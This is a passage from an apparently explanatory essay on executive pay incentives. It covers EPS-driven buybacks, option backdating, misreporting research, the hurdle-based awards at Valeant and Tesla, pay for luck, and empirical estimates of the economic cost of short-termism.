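The right-hand side is the earnings yield, here 5%. The buyback would leave EPS at $1.00 at a borrowing cost of 5% and reduce it to about $0.98 at 6%. The same holds if the company uses its own cash, with *i* as the after-tax interest it gives up.

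The condition is unrelated to whether the buyback is a good idea. If the shares traded at $40, the earnings yield would be 2.5% and the same $200 million would cut EPS to $0.97, even if the shares were worth $60. If they were worth $15, buying them at $20 would still raise EPS, but the company would overpay the shareholders who sell. PwC's *Share Repurchases, Executive Pay and Investment* (2019), a study for the UK government, makes the related point, in defence of buybacks, that a rise in EPS doesn't show that a buyback destroyed value.

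An extra 2% in EPS can decide whether a CEO gets any award when growth is just below a threshold. PwC describes a typical British long-term plan that pays nothing if EPS grows by less than 5% a year over three years, 20% of the award at 5%, and all of it at 10%. Only the final year's EPS counts. If EPS starts at $1.00 and would reach $1.14, it grows by 4.5% a year and the plan pays nothing. A buyback that raises the final figure by 2.2% brings growth to 5.2% a year, and the CEO gets about 24% of the award.

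But buybacks are an expensive way to reach an EPS target. In the example, the company spent 10% of its market value to raise EPS by 2.2%. Companies also calculate EPS on the average number of shares over the period, so a buyback in the last few weeks of the year hardly raises that year's figure. PwC notes that only 12% of the executives in the survey by Graham and colleagues would buy back shares to reach an earnings benchmark, far fewer than would cut spending.

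### Buybacks to meet analysts' forecasts

The best evidence that companies buy back shares to raise earnings per share (EPS) concerns analysts' forecasts rather than pay. *The real effects of share repurchases* (Almeida, Fos and Kronlund, 2016) estimates what each American company's quarterly EPS would have been without its buyback, then compares companies that would have just missed the forecast with those that would have just beaten it. Companies whose EPS would have been a cent apart should have similar prospects, so if their behaviour differs sharply on either side of the forecast, the forecast is probably the reason.

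Almeida and colleagues used quarterly data from 1988 to 2010 to compare companies whose earnings per share, without a buyback, would have landed just above or just below the forecast. The chance of a buyback big enough to add at least a cent to earnings per share was around 3.5% for companies just below the forecast and under 1.5% for those just above. Over the next four quarters, the companies just below the forecast cut capital spending by about 10% of the average, jobs by 5% and research by 3%.

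Shareholders didn't obviously lose when companies beat the earnings forecast by buying back shares. On average, these companies were about as profitable afterwards as those that had beaten it without buybacks, and their share prices reacted just as favourably to the results. Those that also cut investment or jobs in the same quarter got a share price reaction 0.23% weaker and performed somewhat worse later. Using census data on individual plants, Almeida, Ersahin and colleagues found in *Do Short-Term Incentives Affect Long-Term Productivity?* that companies made cuts at productive and unproductive plants alike, so they weren't simply trimming waste.

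The jump in buybacks was much weaker or absent at companies that didn't mention EPS in their proxy statements, the annual documents in which American companies explain executive pay to shareholders. This suggests that pay motivated the buybacks, but a company may mention EPS there because its investors care about it. Its CEO would then want to meet the forecast whatever her contract rewarded.

### Buybacks to meet pay targets

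Cheng, Harford and Zhang (2015), in *Bonus-Driven Repurchases*, tested the link between bonuses and buybacks directly. They read 12,476 proxy statements from 1,423 large American companies for 1993 to 2007. The CEO's bonus depended on EPS in 49% of cases. Those companies bought back shares in 52% of years, compared with 41% for companies whose bonus didn't depend on EPS. When EPS without the buyback would have been just below the bonus threshold, 75% bought back shares.

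Companies that base executive pay on EPS are larger and more profitable than others, which is itself a reason to buy back more shares. Cheng and colleagues adjust for these differences and still find a link between EPS-based pay and buybacks. The 75% figure relates more directly to pay but comes from a small sample of 402 company-years, because only 185 companies disclosed their threshold.

Cheng and colleagues also found that share prices did unusually well after buybacks in general, but not at companies with EPS bonuses. This suggests that low share prices were less likely to be the reason for those companies' buybacks. Few boards seem to have worried about this, since fewer than 0.5% of the proxy statements mentioned that a buyback could affect the bonus.

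PwC's results for Britain were quite different. It studied companies in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest firms on the London market, from 2007 to 2017 and found none that had moved from below its EPS target to above it by buying back shares. It also examined the ten companies that bought back shares and came closest to their target without reaching it. For nine of them, the buyback had almost no effect on EPS. The tenth missed its target despite making one of the largest buybacks in the data.

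Some weaker evidence pointed the other way. Companies that would have just missed their target without a buyback bought back more, by an amount equal to 1.1% of their assets, but the result was significant only at the 10% level and a few large buybacks drove the difference in averages. PwC also surveyed 73 senior executives, who rated long-term pay plans as the least important influence on buybacks, at about 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. The survey is weak evidence, because an executive who had bought back shares to increase her own pay would be unlikely to say so in a government survey.

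Two differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. Relative to their size, American companies spend about three times as much on buybacks as British companies, whose buybacks are often too small to move EPS. PwC also studied three-year plans, whereas Cheng and colleagues studied annual bonuses. Executives can more easily tell in October that they will end the year two cents short of a target than predict that shortfall two years ahead.

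The way researchers sort companies may also matter. Suppose two companies have a threshold of $1.00 and both report EPS of $1.01 after trimming some expenses. One also bought back shares for reasons unrelated to the threshold, which added two cents. Without the buyback its EPS would have been $0.99, so a researcher puts it just below the threshold and the other company just above. If results bunch above thresholds for any reason, as Bennett and colleagues found, this sorting can create a link between near misses and buybacks even if no company bought back shares to reach its threshold.

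Comparing reported EPS avoids this problem. If CEOs regularly used buybacks to reach their targets, companies just above the target should have bought back more shares than companies just below it. Bennett and colleagues were surprised to find that they had bought back less, and PwC also found no sign of larger buybacks above the target. Some American companies probably do use buybacks to hit pay targets, but this seems to be a minor method compared with accruals and spending cuts.

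PwC found that companies with EPS targets in their long-term plans invested about a fifth less than others. It couldn't tell whether the targets caused this, since a board may choose an EPS target because it wants a period of restraint, and the result didn't hold in all of its models. Companies that just met their EPS targets invested no less than those that just missed. London Business School's *Do CEOs' performance targets lead to short-termism?* reports that a later study for the government, covering 2013 to 2019, found no systematic problem of pay causing underinvestment. The same piece adds that CEOs may have little need to cut investment because the thresholds are too easy to reach.

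### Share pay and false accounts

The practices described so far can be legal. Buying back shares or delaying a campaign changes what the company does, and accounting rules leave room for judgment about accruals. Misreporting means publishing figures that break those rules, and the company may later have to correct them in a restatement. Researchers have mostly studied shares and options as a possible cause, because a CEO can gain far more from a share price lifted by false profits than from her bonus.

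In *CEO Incentives and Earnings Management* (2006), Bergstresser and Philippon scored each CEO by dividing the gain she would make from a 1% rise in the share price by the sum of that gain, her salary and her bonus. A CEO who would gain $200,000 and earns $1.8 million in salary and bonus scores 0.1. Companies whose CEOs scored higher used discretionary accruals more. These are the part of accruals that the business doesn't seem to explain. In years when accruals were high, CEOs also exercised unusually many options, and they and other insiders sold a lot of shares. This is close to what Stein's model predicts, but large accruals don't prove that the accounts are false.

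In *The Impact of Performance-Based Compensation on Misreporting*, Burns and Kedia (2006) studied restatements and found that companies were more likely to misreport when the value of the CEO's options was more sensitive to the share price. They found no such link for shares, restricted stock, long-term plans, or salary and bonus.

One explanation for why stock options encourage misreporting is that they protect the holder if the truth comes out. Suppose the honest share price is $50, false accounts would raise it to $60, and discovery would cut it to $30, with both outcomes equally likely. An executive holding a share gains $10 or loses $20, so she loses $5 on average. An executive holding an option to buy at $50 gains $10 or loses nothing, so she gains $5 on average. This protection depends on the option's fixed price. An option to buy at $20 loses $20 in value if the truth comes out, just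 like the share.

Armstrong, Jagolinzer and Larcker (2010) reached a different conclusion in *Chief Executive Officer Equity Incentives and Accounting Irregularities*. They paired CEOs who had strong share incentives with CEOs who had weaker ones at similar companies, and compared how often each group had accounting irregularities, such as restatements. They did not find more irregularities where incentives were stronger, and found some evidence of fewer.

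Matching similar companies can remove an apparent link between share incentives and misreporting. Suppose there are 1,000 fast-growing companies, of which 10% misreport, and 1,000 steady ones, of which 2% do. Pay doesn't affect either rate, but 800 of the fast-growing companies give their CEOs strong share incentives, compared with only 200 of the steady ones.

| | Strong incentives | Weak incentives |
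|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing companies | 80 of 800 misreport (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| Steady companies | 4 of 200 (2%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| All companies | 84 of 1,000 (8.4%) | 36 of 1,000 (3.6%) |

Strong incentives look more than twice as dangerous as weak ones when all the companies are compared, but no different when similar companies are compared. The earlier studies adjusted for growth, size and other traits, but regressions usually do this by assuming that each trait has a simple effect, such as a straight-line one, across all companies. If that assumption is wrong and the two groups of companies are very different, the adjustment can leave some of the false link in place. Matching relies less on such assumptions because it drops companies that have no close counterpart.

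Matching controls only for traits that researchers can see. Boards may give more shares to CEOs they already trust, which would make share pay look safer than it is. Matching companies on how highly the market values them can also remove part of the effect researchers want to study. Jensen argues that an overvalued share price tempts managers to falsify the accounts, especially if they hold a lot of shares, and a high price also makes a CEO's holdings worth more.

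All three studies also focus mainly on how much a CEO's wealth moves with the share price. In Stein's model, the fraction of her shares that she expects to sell soon matters instead. A founder with a billion dollars of shares she will never sell scores very high on the measure used by Bergstresser and Philippon, but has little to gain from misreporting a quarter's earnings. If Stein is right, studies using this kind of measure should get conflicting results, because it groups founders like her with CEOs who plan to sell next month.

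Researchers can also study only the misreporting that is detected. If regulators and lawyers look harder at companies whose executives have made a lot of money, strong incentives will seem to go with more misreporting even if they don't cause any. The claim that share pay leads to accounting fraud is therefore much less secure than the finding that companies land just above their bonus goals.

### Backdated options

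In option backdating, a company picks a past day when its share price was low and records the option award under that date. An option's fixed price is usually the market price on the day of the award, so backdating lets the holder buy shares at the earlier, lower price.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $50 today and traded at $38 six weeks ago. If an executive gets 100,000 options dated today, their fixed price is $50, and she would gain nothing if she could exercise them at once. If the options are backdated to six weeks ago, the fixed price is $38 and she would gain $1.2 million, without having raised the share price, cut research or changed the sales figures. Backdating also makes the accounts false, because the rules of the time let companies leave most options out of their expenses only if the fixed price was at least the market price on the real date of the award.

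Financial economists had known since the 1990s that share prices tended to rise after CEOs received options. They mostly thought companies made awards just before good news, or held back the news until after the award. Lie (2005), in *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards*, examined nearly 6,000 awards made between 1992 and 2002. For awards with no fixed schedule, share prices did unusually badly before the recorded date and unusually well after it.

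Lie then separated out the part of each share's movement that came from the whole market, and found that it also fell before the awards and rose after them. A CEO may know that her company will report good results next week, but she can't know that the whole market is about to rise. Lie concluded that at least some companies had chosen the award dates afterwards.

A rule change allowed a sharper test of whether companies had been timing option awards around news or picking the dates in hindsight. From late August 2002, American executives had to report an award within two business days, whereas before they could often wait for months. The new deadline would make little difference to companies that timed awards around news, but it would give those picking dates in hindsight only two days to choose from.

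Heron and Lie (2007), in *Does Backdating Explain the Stock Price Pattern Around Executive Stock Option Grants?*, found that the pattern became much weaker after the change. Most of what remained fell in the few days between the recorded date of the award and the day the company reported it. The pattern lasted longer for the minority of awards that companies reported late, in breach of the rule.

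## Awards tied to market value, and pay for luck

Executives with backdated options profited from a rise in the share price they had done nothing to cause. An executive can do the same legally if the whole market rises while she holds an award. The largest sums come from awards that pay only when the company's market value (its share price times its number of shares) or its shareholder return reaches a set figure.

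### What a hurdle rewards

Suppose a company is worth $15 billion, and its CEO will get $100 million if it is worth at least $20 billion in three years and nothing otherwise. A steady plan will certainly bring it to $18 billion. A gamble has a 40% chance of bringing it to $20 billion and a 60% chance of cutting it to $10 billion. On average, the gamble leaves the company worth $4 billion less than the steady plan does, but it pays her $40 million, while the steady plan pays her nothing. If the company reaches $21 billion early, she will turn down good projects that might take it back below $20 billion.

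Some awards pay as soon as the company reaches the hurdle, even if its value then falls. If a share price moves at random with no trend, it is twice as likely to touch a hurdle as to finish above it, because a price that has just touched the hurdle is equally likely to finish on either side. Averaging the price over several months makes a brief peak less likely to trigger the award. Splitting the award into many small steps reduces the temptation to gamble, as long as later steps don't pay more for the same rise in value.

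### Michael Pearson's award at Valeant

The steps did get steeper at Valeant, a Canadian drug company. Valeant's *Form 8-K* (2011) describes an award to its CEO, Michael Pearson, that depended on compound annual shareholder return over three years, measured from a starting share price of $54.76.

| Yearly return | Share price needed | Shares Pearson gets | Their value at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
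| Under 15% | – | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | $83.28 | 120,000 | $10.0 million |
| 30% | $120.31 | 240,000 | $28.9 million |
| 45% | $166.94 | 360,000 | $60.1 million |
| 60% or more | $224.30 | 480,000 | $107.7 million |

The number of shares rose in a straight line between tiers, so it jumped only at 15%. But the top payout was almost 11 times the bottom one, for a share price 2.7 times as high. Suppose Pearson could choose between a certain 30% a year and a coin toss between 60% a year and a collapse to $10 a share. Shareholders would do slightly better with the certain return, which would bring the share price to $120, compared with an average of $117 for the coin toss. Pearson's award would be worth an average of $53.8 million with the coin toss, compared with $28.9 million with the certain return.

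Valeant grew by buying other companies' drugs and raising the prices. Senator Susan Collins, who chaired a Senate inquiry, wrote that Valeant had raised the prices of four old drugs by hundreds or thousands of percent and had spent nothing on research for two of them. Such increases bring in cash at once, but they last only as long as insurers, doctors and politicians tolerate them.

Valeant also hid how much it depended on such price increases. In June 2015 it raised the price of Glumetza, a diabetes drug it had just bought, by 500%, which brought in about $110 million on supplies that wholesalers already held. According to the SEC, Pearson and other managers approved recording that revenue under other products. Those products seemed to be selling better than they were, much as idle accounts had inflated Wells Fargo's cross-sell ratio.

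Valeant's shares traded above $260 in August 2015, beyond the award's top tier, but fell below $35 the following March after questions about its prices, its accounts and its ties to a pharmacy called Philidor. Pearson admitted in testimony that he had been "too aggressive" in raising some prices (Fortune, *Valeant CEO to Tell Senate Jacking Up Heart Drug Prices*, 2016). The company later paid $45 million to settle charges of misleading investors (SEC, *Pharmaceutical Company and Former Executives Charged With Misleading Financial Disclosures*, 2020). Pearson paid a $250,000 penalty and reimbursed the company $450,000 (Pathirana, *Bausch Health, Formerly Valeant, to Pay $45M in Settlement*, 2020).

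Stein's model doesn't explain Valeant well, because Pearson's contract barred him from selling most of his award shares until February 2017. Investors and pay experts had praised his pay plan for this restriction. Pearson may have taken a gamble that the contract made attractive, or he may have believed the strategy would last. We can't tell from one company how much the contract mattered, since the board may have chosen both Pearson and his contract because it wanted fast growth.

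Pearson's successor had to buy $5 million of shares with his own money and hold them for at least four years, according to Valeant's *Summary Comparison of Outgoing and Incoming CEO Packages*.

### Elon Musk's 2025 award at Tesla

Tesla's award to Elon Musk combines market value with operating goals. Under the contract in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025), he can earn about 424 million shares in 12 equal batches. The first batch requires a market value of $2 trillion and any one of 12 operating milestones. The second requires $2.5 trillion and any two milestones, and the requirements rise to $8.5 trillion and all 12 milestones for the last batch. Tesla meets a market value target only if both its six-month and 30-day average market values reach it.

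Four of the operating milestones are product goals: 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million subscriptions to Tesla's driving software, 1 million robots delivered and 1 million robotaxis in service. The other eight are levels of adjusted EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, depreciation, share-based pay and a few other items. The table shows how much profit the contract requires if Musk reaches the product goals first.

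| Batch | Market value | Adjusted EBITDA required over a year | Market value as a multiple of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | $2.0 to $3.5 trillion | None | – |
| 5 | $4.0 trillion | $50 billion | 80 |
| 6 | $4.5 trillion | $80 billion | 56 |
| 7 | $5.0 trillion | $130 billion | 38 |
| 8 | $5.5 trillion | $210 billion | 26 |
| 9 | $6.0 trillion | $300 billion | 20 |
| 10 | $6.5 trillion | $400 billion | 16 |
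| 11 | $7.5 trillion | $400 billion, twice | 19 |
| 12 | $8.5 trillion | $400 billion, three times | 21 |

Shares that Musk earns in the first five years vest seven and a half years after the grant, and those he earns later vest after ten. Except to pay tax, he generally can't sell any until five years after earning them. When they vest, he has to give up $334.09 per share, the price on the grant date, so the award works much like a stock option.

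In its appeal for votes, Tesla (2025) argued that it had to "retain and incentivize" Musk. The chair, Robyn Denholm, said that "audacious goals" motivate him and that a similar plan from 2018 had worked very well (Tesla). Musk had threatened to leave unless he was assured of at least 25% of the votes and full pay for his past work, according to BenefitsPRO (2025). The award helps with the first demand because he can vote the shares as soon as he earns them, years before they vest. About 77% of the votes cast in November 2025 were in favour of the award.

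### Whether the operating goals guard against a mere rise in price

A higher share price alone normally doesn't earn Musk any of the award, but the first operating goal, 20 million vehicles delivered in total, is easy to meet. Tesla had already delivered about 8 million when it proposed the award, so it needs to average 1.2 million a year over ten years, compared with about 1.8 million delivered in 2024. Unless its car business shrinks a lot, the first batch depends almost entirely on market value.

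The other product goals are harder. A million working robotaxis would be a real achievement and much harder to fake than bank accounts. But none of these goals requires a profit. The contract excludes free trials from the subscription count but sets no minimum price. One car can count toward three goals if Tesla runs it as a robotaxi with a paid subscription. Musk could therefore earn four batches without reaching any profit milestone. If Tesla had about 3.5 billion shares and a market value of $3.5 trillion, those batches would be worth roughly $93 billion to him after the deduction.

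The profit goals and the market-value condition work best together because they have different weaknesses. The profit goals use adjusted EBITDA, which ignores the cost of equipment wearing out. If Tesla spent $500 billion on factories that lasted ten years and brought in $50 billion a year, it would meet the first profit goal but only get its money back. Investors would probably notice, and the market-value condition would then stop the payout.

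The contract also limits how much growth by acquisition, Valeant's method, can help meet the targets. If Tesla makes a large acquisition, the remaining market-value targets rise by the purchase price. The profit targets rise only if the acquired company has EBITDA of more than $2 billion, so a series of smaller purchases could still help meet them.

Market value alone can be enough to earn an award in two situations. One is a takeover of Tesla. The other is an outside event after the third year, such as new regulation, that seriously hurts Tesla's chances of reaching one of the three newer product goals. In that second case, Musk must also meet the market-value target on a one-year average. This exception protects him from some bad luck, but the market-value targets are not adjusted for good luck in the stock market.

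A milestone also still counts if Tesla's market value later falls. The company's value could pass $2 trillion in a boom and then drop, and Musk would still earn the first batch of shares if Tesla delivered its 20 millionth car years later. But he would gain only what the shares were worth above $334.09 each when they vested. A temporary boom could therefore give him extra votes but little or no money.

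### SpaceX and the spread of large awards

In January 2026, the board of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, granted him a billion restricted shares in 15 batches, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026). No batch vests until there is a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars, and for all of them to vest, SpaceX must also reach a market value of $7.5 trillion. Fortune (2026) estimates that the shares could be worth $600 billion or more, on top of an existing stake worth about $700 billion at the valuation then expected for the company's stock market listing.

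A Martian city would be hard to fake, but building one might cost shareholders more than it ever earned. The award also gives Musk little extra reason to raise SpaceX's value, since his existing stake gains $7 billion from every 1% rise. It could encourage him to put Mars ahead of profit. He held 85.1% of the votes before the listing, so he hardly needed other shareholders' consent.

The AFL-CIO, the main American labor federation, blames Musk's Tesla award for the spread of very large pay plans. BNN Bloomberg's *S&P 500 CEO pay jumps to record as Musk-inspired compensation plans spread* (2026) reports the federation's finding that average S&P 500 CEO pay, excluding Musk, rose 21% to $22.8 million in 2025. One of the federation's leaders said boards now use his award as a reference. But a few huge awards can raise an average a lot, and some of them may never pay out.

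Musk could earn the first batch of his award even if his shareholders would have done better in an index fund. Tesla's market value would reach the first target, $2 trillion, by growing 6.4% a year for ten years, which is less than the American stock market's long-run average return. Reaching the top target, $8.5 trillion, would take growth of about 23% a year. Liz Hoffman of the news site Semafor, one of the defenders Tesla quoted on its campaign site, wrote that Musk gets rich "only if his shareholders get far richer", but that is true only of the higher targets.

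### Paying for a rising market

Suppose Tesla's share price rises by 8% a year for ten years because the whole market does. Tesla would then be worth about $2.3 trillion, and if it had also delivered its 20 million cars, the first batch would bring Musk $13.7 billion. The $334.09 deduction does not rise with the market, so he would be paid for a gain that investors could have had from the market as a whole, which economists call pay for luck.

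Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan tested how common pay for luck is in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?* (2001). They looked for changes in company performance that a CEO can't cause, such as those caused by the world oil price at oil companies. They estimated how much of each company's performance the oil price explained, and then how pay responded to that part alone. They did the same with exchange rates and with the average performance of each industry. CEOs' pay rose about as much for a dollar of performance that came from luck as for a dollar of performance in general.

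Paying for luck can make sense. In an oil boom, for example, rival companies may offer an oil executive more, and shareholders want her to drill more while prices are high. But Bertrand and Mullainathan found less pay for luck at better-governed companies, such as those with a large shareholder on the board. If pay for luck were mostly good contract design, those companies should use it at least as much as others.

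Removing luck from pay also lets a board offer stronger incentives. In the risk model, the best *b* is 1/(1 + *k*σ²*c*), where σ² is the variance of luck. If *k*σ²*c* is 1, the best *b* is 0.5. If three quarters of that variance comes from the market and the board can filter out that part, *k*σ²*c* falls to 0.25 and the best *b* rises to 0.8.

### Comparing a company with its peers

Companies usually try to filter luck out of pay by using relative total shareholder return (TSR), which compares their return with that of other companies. Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, has a target award of $55 million for fiscal 2027, and three quarters of it depends on Apple's return relative to other S&P 500 companies (Gerut, 2026, *Apple CEO John Ternus started Tuesday*). This is stricter than the scheme his predecessor, Tim Cook, had from 2013. Cook could earn 80,000 shares a year, and he would still have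 received half of them if Apple had finished in the bottom third.

The ranking affects only how many shares Ternus gets, though. If Apple's ranking earns him the target number, the performance part of the award is worth about $41 million at the starting share price. If Apple and the market both rise 40%, those shares are worth $58 million, and if both fall 40%, they are worth $25 million.

Some luck also gets into the ranking itself. Roughly speaking,

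company's return = α + β × market return

where α is the part specific to the company and β is how strongly its shares move with the market. Subtracting the market return leaves α + (β − 1) × market return. If β is 1.5 and the market rises 20%, the company beats the market by 10 points even if α is zero. A CEO can raise β by borrowing more, so one who expects a boom can improve her ranking with debt.

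Comparing a company with the S&P 500 gives its board little room to pick weak rivals, but it doesn't remove luck that affects a whole industry. If technology shares boom, Apple will rank higher whatever Ternus does. Comparing a company with similar ones removes more of this luck, but someone has to choose the group. Suppose a company beats 9 of its 20 peers, which puts it at the 45th percentile. On the payout scale in the earlier example of a performance share grant, its CEO would get 83% of her target shares. If the board had replaced three stronger peers with three weaker ones, the company would be at the 60th percentile and she would get 125%. Boards can find a business reason for including or leaving out almost any company, so outsiders would struggle to prove that the board chose weaker peers to raise her pay.

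### When a falling share price brings more shares

Boards also look at what peer companies pay when they set CEO pay. Faulkender and Yang found in 2010 that companies tended to pick highly paid peers, which pushes pay up. Ferrari, Jain and colleagues (2024) warn in *Competitive Pay Policies in CEO Compensation* that if a board sets each year's share award at a dollar value that matches its peers, the CEO gets more shares after the price falls and fewer after it rises.

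Suppose a CEO gets $10 million in shares each year. If the share price is $50 at both of her first two awards, she gets 400,000 shares, worth $20 million. If the price instead falls to $25 before the second award and then recovers to $50, she gets 600,000 shares, worth $30 million, even though the price ends up no higher.

At some companies, CEOs have received fewer shares after the share price rose and more after it fell. Walmart's CEO got shares worth $16.4 million in both 2017 and 2020, but the number of shares fell from about 246,000 to 141,000 because the share price had risen from $66.65 to $115.88. Marathon Oil's share price halved between 2015 and 2018, and its CEO's yearly award of restricted and performance shares more than doubled, from about 217,000 to 455,000.

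Ferrari and colleagues studied 29,808 yearly awards to CEOs of about 1,500 large American companies from 1992 to 2022. On average, a 1% rise in the share price went with an award of 0.51% fewer shares. This reduction grew from about 0.3% in the early years to 0.7% in 2022. It grew more at companies that had relied heavily on options before the accounting rule FAS 123-R made them an expense, which suggests that the rule led boards to think in dollars instead of shares.

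The practice offsets much of what boards gained by paying more in shares. Ferrari and colleagues calculated how much a typical CEO's wealth, including her expected future pay, responds to a 1% rise in shareholder wealth. Over a short period, the response rose from 0.43% in 1996 to 0.68% in 2022. Over a 15-year tenure, it fell from 0.31% to 0.23%, because a rise in the share price now reduces the number of shares she is granted in later years by more than it did in 1996. A single long grant with a fixed number of shares, like Musk's at Tesla, avoids this problem but still pays the CEO for luck.

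Boards have a reason to match peers' pay, because a fall in the share price makes a CEO's unvested shares worth less and lets a rival hire her more cheaply. Ferrari and colleagues don't claim the policy is a mistake overall, but they suggest adjusting the target for past relative performance, so that a company that had beaten its peers by 25% would aim to pay 25% more than the peer level. Few companies report doing this. Directors may not see the need, since most of them also get a fixed dollar amount of shares each year.

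## How large the losses are

Evidence on vesting dates and bonus thresholds shows that executives respond to the measures that decide their pay, but not that their companies would be worth more without those measures. A CEO who cuts research to reach an earnings target may lose a valuable project, or she may drop one she had kept going mostly because she enjoyed it. Economists disagree about how large the total loss is, and some doubt that it is large.

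### Terry's estimate of the cost of earnings targets

In *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, Terry (2023) estimated how much the pressure to meet analysts' profit forecasts costs the American economy. He first looked at about 1,500 companies between 1990 and 2018, comparing those that just met the forecast for the year with those that just missed it. Research spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at the companies that just met it. Their patents also grew 23 percentage points less over the next four years, so they probably cut real research and didn't just relabel costs. Spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear difference. Accounting rules can explain this, because companies deduct research spending from profit at once but spread the cost of a machine over many years.

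To extend these comparisons to the whole economy, Terry built a model in which executives value research more than the owners do, perhaps for the prestige, and boards restrain them by penalizing missed forecasts.

Suppose a CEO owns 1% of a company that already spends the right amount on research, so spending another $1 million would bring in $1 million in present value. The extra spending would cost her nothing, so she will go ahead if she would enjoy it as much as $900 in cash. If it also adds half a percentage point to the chance of missing the profit forecast, a $180,000 penalty for missing would cost her $900 on average, enough to offset that enjoyment. In Terry's full model, managers can partly foresee profit, and those close to the target cut good research to reach it. The best penalty therefore removes only some of the overspending.

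Nobody can observe how much executives enjoy research, so Terry inferred it by simulating 5,000 companies. He adjusted seven unknown quantities until the simulated companies resembled about 2,500 real ones on 12 statistics. One of these was the ratio of companies that just met their forecast to companies that just missed it, which was 1.8 in the data and 2.0 in the model. He estimated that spending a dollar on research feels like spending 91 cents to a manager under no earnings pressure, and about 93 cents to a manager under pressure.

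A rough calculation shows how two cents can affect the economy. If *q* is the cost of a dollar of research as the manager feels it, then in the model

research = constant × *q*^(−1.72)

new products = constant × research^0.42

Raising *q* by 2.7%, from 91 to 93 cents, cuts research by about 4.5% and new products by about 1.9%. New products are the only source of the model's 2% annual growth, so growth falls by about 0.04 percentage points. Terry's full calculation, which includes the badly timed cuts near the target, gives 0.047 points. Without the pressure, output would be about 0.25% higher after five years, and households would gain the equivalent of 1.1% more consumption every year. That gain is close to common estimates of the welfare loss from inflation.

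The average company would be worth 1.25% less without the pressure to meet targets, a loss of $34 million at the median company. Owners gain when their managers do less research, but everyone else loses more than the owners gain, because research at one company gives ideas to others and customers keep part of the benefit from new products.

### What the estimate depends on

In Terry's model, boards choose whatever level of earnings pressure makes the company most valuable, including none, so the model could not have shown that this pressure harms shareholders. The 1.25% is what shareholders gain if boards choose well. In Stein's model, the pressure instead comes from investors trying to forecast earnings, and shareholders lose from it. The difference between companies that just meet and just miss their forecasts is consistent with both models.

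Most of the estimated loss also comes from an effect nobody has observed directly. Only about 3% of results fall in the narrow band at or just above the forecast. If research were 4.4% lower at those companies and normal everywhere else, total research would fall by about 0.13%, compared with 4.5% in the calculation above. The rest comes from managers holding back research every year because they can't be sure where profit will land relative to the forecast. Companies on both sides of the forecast do this, so comparing the two groups can't reveal it.

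Terry shows that when managers know less about the coming result, the gap at the target shrinks but the total loss grows, and this applies to bonus thresholds too. The number of companies landing just above a goal is good evidence that managers respond to it, but a poor measure of the resulting loss.

The model also fits some of the data badly. The correlation between sales growth and research growth is 0.67 in the model and 0.17 at real companies. Terry considers the overall fit good, and in 12 other versions he found growth losses between 0.018 and 0.060 percentage points. The loss roughly halved when he assumed managers knew more than outsiders about which projects were good. An earlier draft with the same title, Terry (2017), reported a loss of 0.1% a year, but its figure of 6% of output over a century implies about 0.06% a year. The estimate is fairly stable if one accepts the assumption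 that managers like research too much.

Companies may also meet forecasts through bookkeeping, which does less harm. *Living up to Analyst Expectations* (Shore 2023) uses mergers between brokerage firms, which change the mix of optimistic and pessimistic analysts following a company for reasons unrelated to its business. When a merger raised forecasts, reported earnings rose about one for one, and the increase came from accruals. Managers in Terry's model can also manipulate accruals, but his estimate of how costly they find this is the least precise of his seven.

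### Listed companies and private ones

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) compared listed American companies with private ones that looked similar, because private companies have no share price to support and no analysts to satisfy. The data on private companies cover about 300,000 company-years from 2001 to 2011 (Asker and Ljungqvist, *Public Companies Exhibit Investment Myopia*). Listed companies invested substantially less, and they increased investment less when their opportunities improved. In a widely reported draft, private companies invested 6.8% of their assets a year and listed ones 3.7%.

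The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings. This pattern is the study's best evidence for short-termism, because Stein's model predicts it and ordinary differences between listed and private companies would not obviously produce it.

But companies choose whether to list, and those that do may be at a stage when they need less new equipment. An early version of the study, *Comparing the Investment Behavior of Public and Private Firms*, found that such lifecycle differences didn't seem to explain the gap, but a 2014 abstract, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *Investment* (2014), says that lifecycle and other prior differences could explain up to a third of it. Naomi Feldman and colleagues later used tax returns and found that listed companies invested more than comparable private ones, especially in research. Even the direction of the gap seems to depend on the data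 and on what counts as investment.

The two losses cannot sensibly be added together. Asker and colleagues mainly measured investment in fixed assets such as buildings and equipment, where Terry found no clear cuts near the forecast. Their findings also differ on what shareholders would want. If closely held private companies invest the right amount, then listed companies invest less than their shareholders would want. In Terry's study, listed companies spend slightly more on research than their shareholders would want, even under pressure.

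Some researchers instead sort listed companies by how long-term they appear to be. *Short Termism* examines one such index, which the consulting firm McKinsey built from five measures. One measure is how much a company invests relative to the wear on its equipment. A company with good opportunities would score well on this whatever its managers' horizon, so its later success would be little evidence that long-term management improves results.

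### Thirty-five years of complaints

Kaplan (2018) points out in *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* that critics have accused American companies of short-termism for at least 35 years. If the critics had been right in the early 1980s, the lack of investment should have reduced profits long ago. Investors in private companies should also have earned unusually high returns from the good projects that listed companies turned down. Kaplan looked at corporate profits, company valuations, venture capital and private equity, and found little evidence of either effect.

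This is a strong argument against the idea that short-termism has crippled American business, but a weak test for a loss as small as the one Terry estimates. If annual growth is 0.047 percentage points lower for 35 years, the economy ends up about 1.6% smaller. That difference is too small to find in the history of corporate profits, which also depend on taxes, competition and interest rates. High profits and valuations are also consistent with Terry's model, because earnings pressure raises the value of companies in it.

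Mark Roe, a Harvard law professor, argues in *Missing the Target* (2022) that investors will pay for distant profits, and that the stock market's most valuable companies include some that invested for years before earning much. Fortune (2025) noted that Amazon, Google and Meta report every quarter and still spend billions on futuristic projects. These examples count against the claim that investors are impatient. They don't address Stein's argument, which concerns spending that investors can't see, because investors can easily see a famous research program. The founders of Google and Meta also control most of the votes, so they have less to fear from a bad quarter than most CEOs.

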